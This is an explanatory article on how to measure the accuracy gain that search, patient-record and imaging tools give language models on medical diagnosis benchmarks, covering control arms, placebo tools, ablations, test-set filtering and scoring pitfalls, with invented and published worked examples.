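# Measuring how much search, patient-record and imaging tools improve language models' medical diagnoses

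## What the tools do and what a diagnosis benchmark measures

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing that includes medical textbooks and journal articles, so it can often name a likely disease from a description of a patient. Computer diagnosis is much older than language models, and researchers have tried AI programs on published clinical cases for about half a century (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*). More recently, programs have become able to look things up before they answer.

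A tool is a program outside the language model that the model can call while answering, such as a search engine, a database or an image classifier. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, found 223 studies of healthcare AI systems that use tools or otherwise work in several steps. Many papers in this field report that tools raise accuracy on a diagnosis benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases with known answers. The reported gain is the model's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. Its meaning depends on the kind of help the tool gave and on what the benchmark counted as correct.

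### How a model calls a tool

A language model cannot run a search or open a database. It can only write text, and a tool call is a piece of text in an agreed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the sequence:

1. The developer gives the model the user's question and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the form its input must take.
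2. The model writes a request that contains the name of one tool and the input for it.
3. Ordinary code outside the model reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model continues from the longer text, either with another request or with an answer.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops making requests. The model has access only to the tool's description and whatever the tool returns, not to its inner workings.

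The backbone is the language model without its tools. The harness is everything that lets the backbone plan, call tools and commit to an answer: the prompts, the loop and the limits. A backbone is an agent when its harness lets it decide which tools to call and when to stop, so the same backbone can be an agent in one study and a plain question-answerer in another.

The harness can change a score even when the tool stays the same. Dr. CaBot, the diagnostic system that Buckley and colleagues built, can search a collection of 1.6 million article abstracts up to 25 times, and each search returns five abstracts. Lowering that limit would change the system being tested. Limits can also end a case early. When Claude uses web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and caps the number of rounds. If Claude reaches the cap, the reply comes back unfinished and marked as paused. A harness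 that doesn't send the conversation back for completion may have no diagnosis to record for that patient. The request format also matters. Claude calls some tools more reliably because it was trained on their exact format, and it does less well with a custom tool that does the same job. A measured gain therefore applies to a particular combination of backbone, harness and tool.

### One patient, three tools

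An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, comes to an emergency department after four days of worsening breathlessness. The harness gives the backbone this one-sentence description and three tools. The tool calls below follow the order of an example in *MedOrch* by He, Li and colleagues (2025), which describes a system with the same kinds of tools.

The backbone first requests a web search for causes of breathlessness that worsens over several days in older adults. The search engine returns extracts from medical pages, which contain general information and nothing about this woman. They list heart failure, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lungs, a flare of chronic lung disease and anemia. One explains that a high blood level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, suggests heart failure.

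Next the backbone sends a request in ordinary language for her past illnesses, her medicines and today's blood results. A text-to-SQL tool turns the request into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and runs it on the hospital's records. The results show a heart attack six years ago, a prescription for water tablets that ran out last month, a normal blood count and a BNP level several times the upper limit. The backbone then removes anemia from its list of possible diagnoses and moves heart failure to the top.

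The last call sends her chest X-ray to an image-analysis program, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several findings: 0.93 for an enlarged heart, 0.88 for fluid around the lungs, and 0.07 for pneumonia. The backbone writes "acute heart failure" and makes no further request, so the harness records that as the diagnosis.

All three calls helped, but in different ways. The search added general medical knowledge, which is the same for every patient, so its value depends on how much of that knowledge the backbone already has from training. Buckley and colleagues tested literature retrieval by giving models 659 claims from medical articles and asking for the source of each. Dr. CaBot, which can search a collection of abstracts, had the right article among its first ten suggestions for 54% of the claims, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, without retrieval. The difference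 was large because exact citations are hard to recall and the collection covered every journal in the test. Searching for the causes of breathlessness, which are in any textbook, may add nothing to what a strong backbone already has.

The record query added facts about this patient, such as her BNP level, that the model could not have learned in training. Such facts raise accuracy whether or not the model uses a tool to get them. Buckley and colleagues also gave o3 published cases one event at a time, with no tool for fetching them, and its accuracy rose by 28 percentage points between the first event and the fifth. If one version of a system can query the record and the other sees only the opening sentence, the difference between their scores will largely reflect the value of the facts themselves, which would also improve a doctor's accuracy.

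The imaging tool let text-only backbone models use an X-ray that was already part of the case by turning it into written findings. Many current backbones accept images directly, so for them the tool provides a second reading of an image they can already examine.

Which comparison is fair depends on these differences. Researchers call each configuration in a comparison an arm. In a test of search, both arms should receive the same facts about the patient and differ only in whether they can look up general knowledge. A test of record access needs an arm that receives the relevant facts directly, so that researchers can separate the skill of finding those facts from the benefit of having them. For an imaging tool, the natural comparison is the same backbone given the same image without the tool, if the backbone can process images.

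### The kinds of benchmark

Most medical benchmarks have the structure described in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026): a fixed input, a single response and a reference answer. In a diagnosis benchmark, the reference answer is the diagnosis that counts as correct, called the reference diagnosis. This structure doesn't suit agents well because they gather part of their input as they work, and some newer benchmarks allow for that.

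**Examination questions.** These are multiple-choice questions written for doctors or medical students, and a computer can mark them without any medical judgment.

- MedQA comes from medical licensing examinations. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 questions in English, each with four options; in one, a paragraph of history and urine results leads to the question of what is causing a young man's painful urination.
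- MedMCQA, from Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), has about 193,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate entrance examinations and mock tests. They average about 13 words and range over 21 subjects, and many ask for a drug or a procedure, so a score on the whole set is only partly a measure of diagnosis.
- MedXpertQA is a harder set of 4,460 questions across 17 specialties, with ten options for text questions and five for those with images. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) removed questions that human candidates or AI models found too easy.

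Random guessing would score 25% on the four-option sets and 10% on the text half of MedXpertQA. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, and their average scores were 78% on MedQA, 66% on MedMCQA and 24% on the text half of MedXpertQA. These averages show which sets are harder but are a poor guide to how the strongest models score. Zuo and colleagues cite a MedQA score of 96% for an OpenAI model from 2024, so a tool could add at most four points. Querying patient records cannot help on any of the three sets, because each question already contains every fact about the patient that the candidate is supposed to have.

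The best-known source of published case challenges is the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. Each presents a real patient's history and test results, and an expert then works through the possible diagnoses. The model must name the disease without a list of options. Buckley and colleagues built the CPC-Bench benchmark from 7,102 of these conferences. They caution that these are teaching cases, which editors have packed with relevant information and which lean towards rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones.

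In a simulated consultation, the model has to ask for the information it needs. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark that turns 304 of the journal's cases into encounters that open with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model holds the full file and releases a finding only when the system being tested asks the right question or orders the right test. AgentClinic, another benchmark of this type, stages dialogues modelled on the exams in which medical students interview an actor.

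Diagnosis tasks can be built from hospital data such as MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version covers 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospitalizations, and its tables of laboratory results, prescriptions and diagnoses suit a text-to-SQL tool (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Its companion, MIMIC-CXR, holds 377,110 chest X-ray images from the same hospital, with a radiologist's report for each examination (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*).

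Neither collection was created as a test, so researchers have to derive the correct answers from existing records. The diagnoses in the MIMIC-IV tables are billing codes that trained staff assigned after reading the signed notes, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. The order of the codes is an unreliable guide to which illness mattered most. For the X-rays, a program searched the text of each report for fourteen labels such as pneumonia and pleural effusion, according to the 2026 paper *RoentMod*. Comparing an imaging tool's answers with these labels therefore measures how often the tool agrees with the program's reading of the radiologist's report.

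### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy gain

On a benchmark with many possible diseases, accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's final diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. A tool's accuracy gain is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it on the same cases, in percentage points. Sensitivity and specificity apply to one disease at a time. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies as having it. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system identifies as not having it.

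Suppose a benchmark has 200 breathless patients, 50 of whom have heart failure. A language model that accepts images classifies each patient as having heart failure or not, first from the X-ray alone and then from the X-ray with the help of the image-analysis tool.

| | Tool off | Tool on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure correctly identified (of 50) | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Heart failure correctly ruled out (of 150) | 135 | 129 | −6 |
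| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 87% | +4.5 points |

The tool raises accuracy by 4.5 points, from 165 correct answers to 174. With it, the system misses 5 patients with heart failure, down from 20, but wrongly diagnoses heart failure in 21 patients with healthy hearts, up from 15. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and accuracy counts the two equally.

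Accuracy depends on how common the disease is among the cases. If 50 of 200 patients have the disease, a system that answered "no" for all of them would score 75%, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so a study of an imaging tool should report sensitivity and specificity for each finding. Multiple-choice and case-challenge benchmarks usually report accuracy alone, because any one disease may appear only once or twice.

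A paper can correctly describe the result in the table in several ways. Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points, or by 5.5% of its starting value, and errors fell by 26%, from 35 to 26. Only the percentage-point figure is the accuracy gain. If a paper reports one of the other figures instead, readers can still calculate the gain as long as the paper gives both accuracies.

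## Deciding what "without the tool" means

The measured accuracy gain depends on which score researchers subtract. Suppose an agent with web search diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, while its underlying model scores 51% alone and 55% in the same harness without search. Subtracting the first score gives a gain of 9 points. Subtracting the second gives a gain of 5 points, because the harness accounts for the other 4. A paper could present either figure as the gain from search, but only the 5-point figure isolates the effect of search.

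### Six possible arms

| Arm | What the backbone has | Compare with | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare backbone | The case and a request for a diagnosis | Any other arm | Is the whole system better than the model alone? |
| Tools off | The same harness, with an empty tool list | Bare backbone | Does the harness help by itself? |
| Tools available | The same harness, with tools it may call | Tools off | What does access to the tools add? |
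| Tool use encouraged or forced | The same tools, with an instruction or rule to call them | Tools available | Was the model calling them too rarely? |
| Placebo tool | The same tools, returning irrelevant or corrupted output | Tools available | Does the content of the results matter? |
| Full information | Every relevant fact about the patient, in the prompt | Tools available | How much accuracy does the model lose by having to find the facts? |

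The prompt for the tools-off arm should match the tool arm's prompt in everything except the list of tools. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that translate mathematics into Lean, a language that computers can check, and changed only the block of the prompt that describes the tools. If the other instructions had also differed between arms, an effect of their wording could have been mistaken for an effect of the tools.

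The tool-calling format can itself lower a model's score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave models school mathematics problems with distracting text added. When the models had to write in the tool-calling format, with no tools to call, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 78.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 90.7% to 86.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. An experiment therefore also needs to test the bare backbone, which is the model without the tool-calling harness. If the tools-off arm scores well below the bare backbone, part of the apparent gain from the tool only makes up for accuracy lost to the harness.

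A model with access to a tool may never call it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for every task, whether the agent called the tool, whether the control arm could reach the same thing another way, and whether both arms had equivalent information about the task. A "no search" arm fails the second check if it has a code tool that can open web pages. How often the agent calls the tool affects the overall gain. If the agent uses search in half the cases and gains 8 points in those, the gain over the whole benchmark is about 4 points. Both numbers are useful, but a paper should state which one it reports.

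Access to a tool can also change a model's answer when the tool adds no information. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ask the same question with and without a tool that the question doesn't require. A diagnostic version would use cases whose text already contains every fact in the patient's record, and would add a record-query tool in one arm. Any fall in accuracy in that arm would then be due to having the tool available.

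### When only one arm can see the scans

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) tested an agent built on GPT-4 with 20 fictional cancer patients. The agent's tools could analyze scans and microscope slides, look up cancer mutations, search Google and PubMed, and do arithmetic. For every case, its harness also retrieved passages from a collection of about 6,800 medical documents. The researchers listed 109 statements that complete answers should contain, such as particular treatments or tests. GPT-4 alone covered 33 of them (30.3%), and the agent covered 95 (87.2%).

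"GPT-4 alone" was the same version of the model with the same settings, prompted to reason step by step but given no tools or document retrieval. It also had no access to the images, because this version of GPT-4 processed only text and the scans and slides reached the agent through tools.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agents for Clinical Decision Making in Oncology* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same project, includes a case that shows the effect clearly. The patient is a 33-year-old woman with bile duct cancer. The prompt lists two image files, one from September 2023 and one from February 2024, and the model must say what the new MRI scan shows and whether the metastasis has grown. The agent sent both images to a program that outlines tumors, received areas of 133 and 518, and divided one by the other to find that the tumor was 3.89 times as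 large. A model without tools has only the file names and the written notes. These notes included the coordinates of a box around the tumor on each date, and the second box is larger, so a model that compared them could have guessed that the tumor had grown. It could not have measured the tumor or checked the scan for anything the notes left out.

GPT-4 therefore had less information without the tools than with them, by design. Ferber and colleagues counted a tool as required if the prompt asked for it or if the question could not be answered without its output, and they write that the second criterion was met in almost all situations. In some of their examples, GPT-4 alone replied that it could not solve the case and offered hypothetical answers.

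The 57-point difference combines the effects of the facts in the images, the medical knowledge from searches and documents, and the extra work the harness made the model do, including splitting each query into as many as 12 smaller ones and checking its own citations. The study had no full-information arm, in which GPT-4 would have received the scan findings, tumor measurements and mutation results in writing, with no tools. Such an arm would have separated the effect of the facts from the other two. If GPT-4 had covered 80% of the statements in that arm, most of the gain would have come from having the facts. The study also ran each case once, and its assessors knew which system had produced the answers.

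The result shows that a text-only model can use image programs to answer questions it could not otherwise answer, but not how much tools improve a model's judgment about a patient whose facts it already has. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes the agent as markedly more accurate than GPT-4 alone, which a reader could easily take as a finding about judgment.

### From backbone to agent in steps

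Three of the same researchers also worked on *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), a later study with more arms. It used AgentClinic, the benchmark of simulated consultations, whose MedQA version has 214 cases made from examination questions. The system under test has up to 20 turns to question the simulated patient and request test results, so every arm could obtain the same facts about the patient by asking.

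The backbone was Llama-4, a 2025 model from Meta. The harness was OpenManus, an open-source agent system with tools for browsing the web, running code and editing text. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Arm | Accuracy | Change from previous arm | Cases with a web search | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | – | 0 | 14,576 |
| OpenManus | 48.1% | −3.3 points | 106 | 92,954 |
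| OpenManus with a physician-assistant prompt | 56.5% | +8.4 points | 154 | 142,316 |
| The same, with tool use encouraged | 60.3% | +3.8 points | 204 | 168,957 |

Accuracy rose 8.9 points from top to bottom, or 19 more correct diagnoses out of 214, but the gain was not statistically significant. One of the steps, adding the harness and its tools, lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The study did not test the harness with its tools turned off, so this drop could be due to the harness, the tools, or chance.

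The biggest improvement came with a new prompt that told the system to act as a physician's assistant and included worked examples meant to stop the model from inventing facts. Llama-4 alone could have been given the same prompt but wasn't, and that test would show how much of the 8.9 points required an agent. The prompt also led the agent to search in 154 cases, up from 106, so its own effect can't be separated from the effect of more searching.

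The last step kept the same tools and strengthened the instruction to use them, but the conversations with the patient also grew longer. OpenManus averaged 6.5 exchanges to reach a diagnosis in its original form and 9.2 with tool use encouraged, so the final agent may have done better partly because it asked the patient more questions.

On 200 cases built from MIMIC-IV hospital records, the same four arms scored 21.0%, 24.0%, 28.0% and 27.5%. Encouraging tool use made no difference here beyond a single case, though it raised consumption to 217,425 tokens per case. (The score for Llama-4 alone is 21.0% in the paper's table of results and 24.0% in its text. The table is probably right, because the confidence interval beside the figure fits 21.0%.)

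Liu and colleagues also tested the original OpenManus on MedAgentsBench, a set of 862 difficult multiple-choice questions. It scored 30.3%, significantly more than the 23.2% for Llama-4 alone. GPT-4.1, a different backbone, scored 28.8% without tools, not significantly different from OpenManus. The comparison with Llama-4 estimates what the harness and tools added to one backbone. The comparison with GPT-4.1 suggests that someone choosing a system might do about as well by switching models and leaving out the agent, but it doesn't isolate the tools' contribution, because the backbone changed as well.

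The choice of baseline made even more difference when the researchers added a medical image-analysis tool:

| Test | Llama-4 alone | Original OpenManus | OpenManus with the vision tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 journal image cases, image given at the start | 25.0% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| The same cases, image given on request | 30.0% | 17.5% | 29.2% |
| 58 image questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark | 10.3% | 5.2% | 15.5% |

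If the paper had compared only the two agents, it could have reported gains of 8 to 12 points from the vision tool. But Llama-4 accepts images itself, and compared with Llama-4 alone, the agent with the tool got three more cases right in the first test, one fewer in the second and three more in the third. The gap between the two agents also includes any effect of the physician-assistant prompt and the encouragement to use tools, which only the agent with the vision tool had. Isolating the vision tool's effect would require another arm with those prompts but no vision tool.

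A baseline can also be low for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge. GPT-4.1 scored 3.3% on the journal cases with the image given at the start, mainly because 93% of its consultations ended without a diagnosis. Almost any harness that made it give a diagnosis would show a large gain.

### Matching the computation

Extra computation can raise accuracy without any tool, which confounds the comparison when the tool arm uses more of it. A model that writes out more reasoning has more chances to notice a mistake, and a model that attempts a case several times can discard an answer that differs from the rest. If the tool arm searches, reads and reconsiders before answering while the other arm answers at once, some of the gain may come from the reconsidering. In the MedQA consultations, the most accurate agent used nearly 12 times as many tokens as Llama-4 alone. On MedAgentsBench, OpenManus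 used 29,150 tokens per question and Llama-4 used 276, which left Llama-4 little room to reason in writing.

Researchers can give the no-tool arm a comparable budget in several ways. They can ask for longer reasoning, or have the model review its first diagnosis as many times as the agent calls a tool. They can also run each case k times and score the most common diagnosis (majority@k). Scoring a case as correct if any attempt is right (best@k) would not be a fair match, because it uses the answer key to pick out the correct attempt, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

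The number of attempts depends on what the researchers match. Llama-4 could have tried each MedQA consultation 11 times with the tokens used in one run of the final agent, but only twice in the same time, because the agent took 69 seconds per case and Llama-4 took 32. The two ratios differ so much partly because an agent's token count includes text that the model rereads at every step, and reading is faster and cheaper than writing. Careful researchers report tokens read, tokens written, time and cost for each arm, and state which they matched.

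*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial control of this kind. Its agent questions a simulated patient for up to 20 turns and normally stops once it is 95% confident, after about 16 turns on average. In one arm, every consultation ran to turn 20. Accuracy was 51.6%, against 51.7% with early stopping, so longer conversations alone did not help. This arm controls only for the number of turns. The complete MeDxAgent system also consults ten simulated physicians from turn 10 onward, so a fair comparison would give the simpler agent about as many model calls as the complete system.

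### Placebo tools

A placebo tool accepts the same calls as the real tool and returns nothing useful. Both arms write requests, wait for results and read them, so a difference in their scores comes from the content of the results. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used a placebo as one link in a chain of arms, each of which adds one element to the one before. Accuracy for GPT-4.1-mini was as follows:

| Arm | School mathematics | General-knowledge questions (HotPotQA) |
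|---|---|---|
| No tools | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Tool-calling format, no tools | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Placebo tool | 48.8% | 84.9% |
| Real tool | 76.6% | 86.4% |

On the mathematics problems, where the tool was a calculator, the total change of −14.1 points breaks down into −4.0 for the format, −37.9 for the calling procedure and +27.8 for the calculator's results. Comparing the real calculator only with the placebo would therefore show a gain of 28 points, even though the tool made the model worse overall. In another arm the tool returned the correct final answer, and GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2%, below its score with no tools, so most of the loss came from the calling procedure. The same breakdown can be calculated for any model, but these were small models working on text full of distractions, and a current model may lose much less from calling a tool.

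In a test of search, a placebo has to return some text, and even irrelevant text can affect accuracy. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), mixing 20 unrelated documents into the search results cut one Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on biomedical questions from 66% to 26%, and many models did worse than with no retrieval. But *The Powerless Noise* (2026) found that adding random documents generally improved performance in a realistic setup on other questions. A placebo arm may therefore score higher or lower than the tools-off arm, so a paper needs to report both. The placebo should also return about as many documents as the real tool, of about the same length, so that the documents differ only in relevance.

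Giving the model corrupted tool output tests whether it relies on the tool. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses both random passages and fluent, on-topic passages with the wrong key names. For the 71-year-old woman with breathlessness, a corrupted record query might return a normal BNP level. If accuracy falls across many such cases, the model was using the results. Otherwise, it either ignored the tool or had enough evidence from elsewhere.

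### Crediting several tools

When an agent has more than one tool, researchers can measure each tool's contribution by adding it to an agent that has none or by removing it from an agent that has them all (leave-one-out ablation). The two methods give different results when the tools provide some of the same information.

Suppose an agent has web search, a record query and an image-analysis program, and that the patient's record often contains a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. The record query and the image program then frequently supply the same finding. Invented accuracies for every combination might look like this:

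| Tools | Accuracy | Tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Search and record | 66% |
| Search | 52% | Search and imaging | 62% |
| Record | 64% | Record and imaging | 65% |
| Imaging | 60% | All three | 67% |

The methods credit the tools as follows, in percentage points:

| Tool | Added to no tools | Removed from all three | Average over all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 | 2 | 2 |
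| Record | 14 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Imaging | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Sum | 26 | 8 | 17 |

The three tools together add 17 points. Adding each tool alone gives gains that total 26 points, because the X-ray finding available through both imaging and the record query is counted twice. Removing one tool at a time hardly counts that finding, because when either of those two tools is removed, the other still provides it. Some papers instead add the tools one after another and report each increase, so a tool's credit depends on the order. Imaging adds 10 points if it comes before the record query and 1 point if it comes after.

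A full factorial design tests every combination of tools, so three tools require eight arms. The average in the last column is the tool's main effect. For imaging, it is the mean of the gains (10, 10, 1 and 1) in the four pairs of arms that differ only in the imaging tool. The four separate gains are often more useful than the average, because a hospital whose system can already query records should expect 1 point from the imaging tool, while a clinic without access to records should expect 10.

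The study of Lean translation by Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues shows the same pattern in real data. On 400 theorems, they tested all eight combinations of search, a specialist translation model and feedback from a program that checks the code. Search alone raised the share of faithful translations from 19.75% to 33%, a gain of 13.25 points. It added 0.75 points when the checker's feedback was already available, and 1.75 points when both other tools were. The checker's error messages dealt with most of the mistakes that search would have prevented. The 13.25 points may overstate the effect of search, though, because without tools the model gave only a single reply, so the gain includes any benefit of working in steps.

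Each new tool doubles the number of arms, so testing every combination of five tools takes 32. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studied four components with a half-fraction, which used 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen to keep each component's main effect separate from the overlap between any two components. A half-fraction of three tools has only four arms, so the overlap between two tools can't be distinguished from the effect of the third.

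A tool can also help only when it is combined with other components. MeDxAgent adds four components to a simpler agent that scored 52.8%. One of them is a tool in the strict sense, a search of a medical knowledge graph, which is a database that links symptoms to diseases. When Sanghvi and colleagues added only the search, accuracy fell to 51.7%. The complete system scored 57.4%, and removing the search lowered that to 56.0%. The search therefore looks harmful by 1.1 points when tested alone, but helpful by 1.4 points when tested as part of the complete system. The researchers explain that the agent gave too much weight to the diseases the graph suggested and stopped asking questions too soon, and that the other components corrected this.

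### The share of the possible gain

A gain of 10 points means more when only 12 were available than when 40 were. If a study has a full-information arm, it can report the share of the possible gain that the system recovered:

share = (tool − baseline) / (full information − baseline)

Sanghvi and colleagues use this measure on MeDxBench, their benchmark of 4,421 cases from five public sources. The simulated patient answers only from the written case and says "I don't know" to anything else. Using GPT-4o, a basic questioning agent scored 47.1% and MeDxAgent scored 57.4%. GPT-4o scored 66.8% when given the whole case. MeDxAgent therefore closed 10.3 of the 19.7 points between the basic agent and the whole-case score, or 52.3% of the gap.

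The numerator of the 52.3% figure is the whole system's gain of 10.3 points. About 4.6 of those points came from two changes to the prompt, which told the agent to ask for age and sex first and to keep track of its remaining questions. Removing the knowledge graph reduced the gain by 1.4 points. The 52.3% therefore reflects how the agent conducts a consultation, and very little of it comes from a tool.

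The single figure also hides a wide range:

| Source of cases | Cases | Baseline | MeDxAgent | Full information | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 200 | 52.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 108% |
| DiagnosisArena | 897 | 18.8% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 67% |
| MedMCQA | 847 | 57.3% | 69.8% | 76.3% | 66% |
| MedQA | 1,489 | 45.9% | 56.9% | 68.6% | 48% |
| PubMed case reports | 988 | 60.9% | 66.6% | 92.0% | 18% |

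The overall accuracies are plain averages of the five rows, so the 200 cases from CRAFT-MD count as much as the 1,489 from MedQA. Weighting every case equally lowers the share to about 45%. With Grok-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 as the backbone, the share falls below 20%.

A share above 100% is possible because the full-information score is itself a measurement, subject to chance. On CRAFT-MD, MeDxAgent beat that score by two cases, a difference that could easily be chance. The full-information score can also be too high. Sanghvi and colleagues suspect that some of the PubMed reports were in GPT-4o's training data, and a model that recognizes a complete published report can name the disease without diagnosing it. That would raise the full-information score and thus the apparent room for improvement, making the agent's share look smaller.

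The share becomes unstable when the full-information arm is only slightly better than the baseline. If their accuracies are 2 percentage points apart, a one-point change in the tool arm's accuracy moves the share by 50 percentage points. Papers that report a share should therefore also report all three accuracies.

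## Choosing the cases and scoring the diagnoses

The choice of cases limits how much a tool can improve accuracy, and the scoring rule determines how much of that improvement shows up in the result. Researchers should choose both before they run any arm of the study, because choices made after seeing the results can favor one arm.

### Ceilings and filtered test sets

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions in *From Small to Large*, and scores on MedQA ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%. A search tool could add at most 5.3 points to the best model's score but up to 32.5 points to the weakest model's, so a paper that uses a weak model can report a larger gain. The best model's possible gain may be smaller than 5.3 points, because some reference answers may be wrong. To find suspect questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal selected those that all twelve of their main models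 missed and on which at least eight models gave the same answer.

When models score near the top of a test, one response is to keep only the hard questions. In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) built the 862-question set on which OpenManus beat Llama-4 by 7 points. They drew on eight existing datasets and kept questions that fewer than half of the models they tested had answered correctly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 88.2% on all of MedQA and 32.2% on the MedQA questions that passed the filter. That left plenty of room for improvement, and the best agent framework raised o3-mini's accuracy from 27.8% to 35.1%.

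The filter has two benefits. Medical students judged that the hard questions needed more steps of reasoning, and the models were less able to complete the text of these questions from memory. But a filter of this kind also selects questions that a model missed by chance. A question that a model gets right half the time is more likely to enter the set if the model happened to miss it. The model's score will then rise on the next run even if nothing else changes, an effect called regression to the mean.

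Suppose a model takes a 1,000-question test. It always gets 700 right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 200 right. It scores 80%, and researchers keep the 200 questions it missed, which are the 100 it always gets wrong and 100 of the even-chance ones.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 200 it missed |
|---|---|---|
| First run, used for filtering | 80% | 0% |
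| Same model, run again | 80% | 25% |
| Same model with a tool that corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 | 80% | 50% |

Running the same model again on the filtered set produces an apparent gain of 25 points, although the model hasn't changed. Researchers can prevent this error by discarding the first run and testing the baseline again. But a new baseline doesn't reveal the harm a tool does on questions that the filter removed. The hypothetical tool fixes 50 answers that the model always got wrong and causes errors on 50 that it always got right, so overall accuracy stays the same. On the filtered set, it still beats the new baseline by 25 points because the filter removed all the questions on which the tool causes errors.

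Filtering with a panel of models, as Shao and colleagues did, weakens both effects but does not remove them if the panel resembles the baseline. It is safer to select hard questions using models that appear in none of the arms, and to report the gain on the unfiltered set as well. If the hard questions make up a tenth of that set and the tool does not change the score on the rest, a 7-point gain on the hard questions is 0.7 points overall.

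### Answer options, published cases and ordinary patients

Answer options make a question much easier. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and asked for a written answer, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Options also shrink the measured gain from a tool. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a tool that raises *k* by 10 points raises the score by only 7.5 points. But options give a model with a search tool a short list of diseases to look up, which a real patient would not provide. A gain measured on multiple-choice questions may therefore be larger or smaller than the gain on the same questions without options.

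Published case reports usually require a written diagnosis, but the people who wrote them already knew the answer. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used reports from Eurorad, a European library of radiology cases. The researchers discarded 2,894 of 4,827 reports because the description stated the diagnosis outright, and they warn that the wording and emphasis of the rest may still have helped the models. They also tested the models on 60 unpublished brain scans from a hospital. GPT-4o scored 79.6% on the published cases and 76.7% on the unpublished ones, while Llama-2-70B, an older model, fell from 47.8% to 31.7%. Llama-2-70B may have memorized some of the published reports, but the drop could also have other causes, because the hospital set was small and covered only the brain.

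Among ordinary patients, the mix of diseases affects how much a tool can improve the score. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called MIRA on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, each involving one of eight diseases. MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of all cases correctly, including 98.6% of the appendicitis cases and 72.4% of the pneumonia cases. An extra tool could therefore add at most 1.4 percentage points for appendicitis and 27.6 for pneumonia. Researchers could double or halve the possible overall gain by changing the mix of diseases. If a paper claims that a tool would help in an emergency department, its mix of diseases should match that of the patients who go there.

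### AgentClinic and its settings

A simulated consultation adds settings of its own. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentClinic*, describe the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used for their OpenManus comparison. Four language-model agents take part, and each receives different information:

- The doctor is the model under test. It starts with a short instruction, such as to evaluate a patient with chest pain and palpitations.
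- The patient has the symptoms and medical history but not the diagnosis.
- The measurement agent has the examination findings and test results, and releases them on request.
- The moderator has the reference diagnosis and decides whether the doctor's answer names the same disease.

With GPT-4, a 2023 model, as the doctor, changing the usual limit of 20 turns changed accuracy on the cases made from MedQA questions:

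| Turns allowed | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 38% | 52% | 48% | 43% |

The fall at 10 turns happened partly because GPT-4 sometimes gave no diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the decline beyond 20 turns came from the conversation getting longer, which a current model might handle better.

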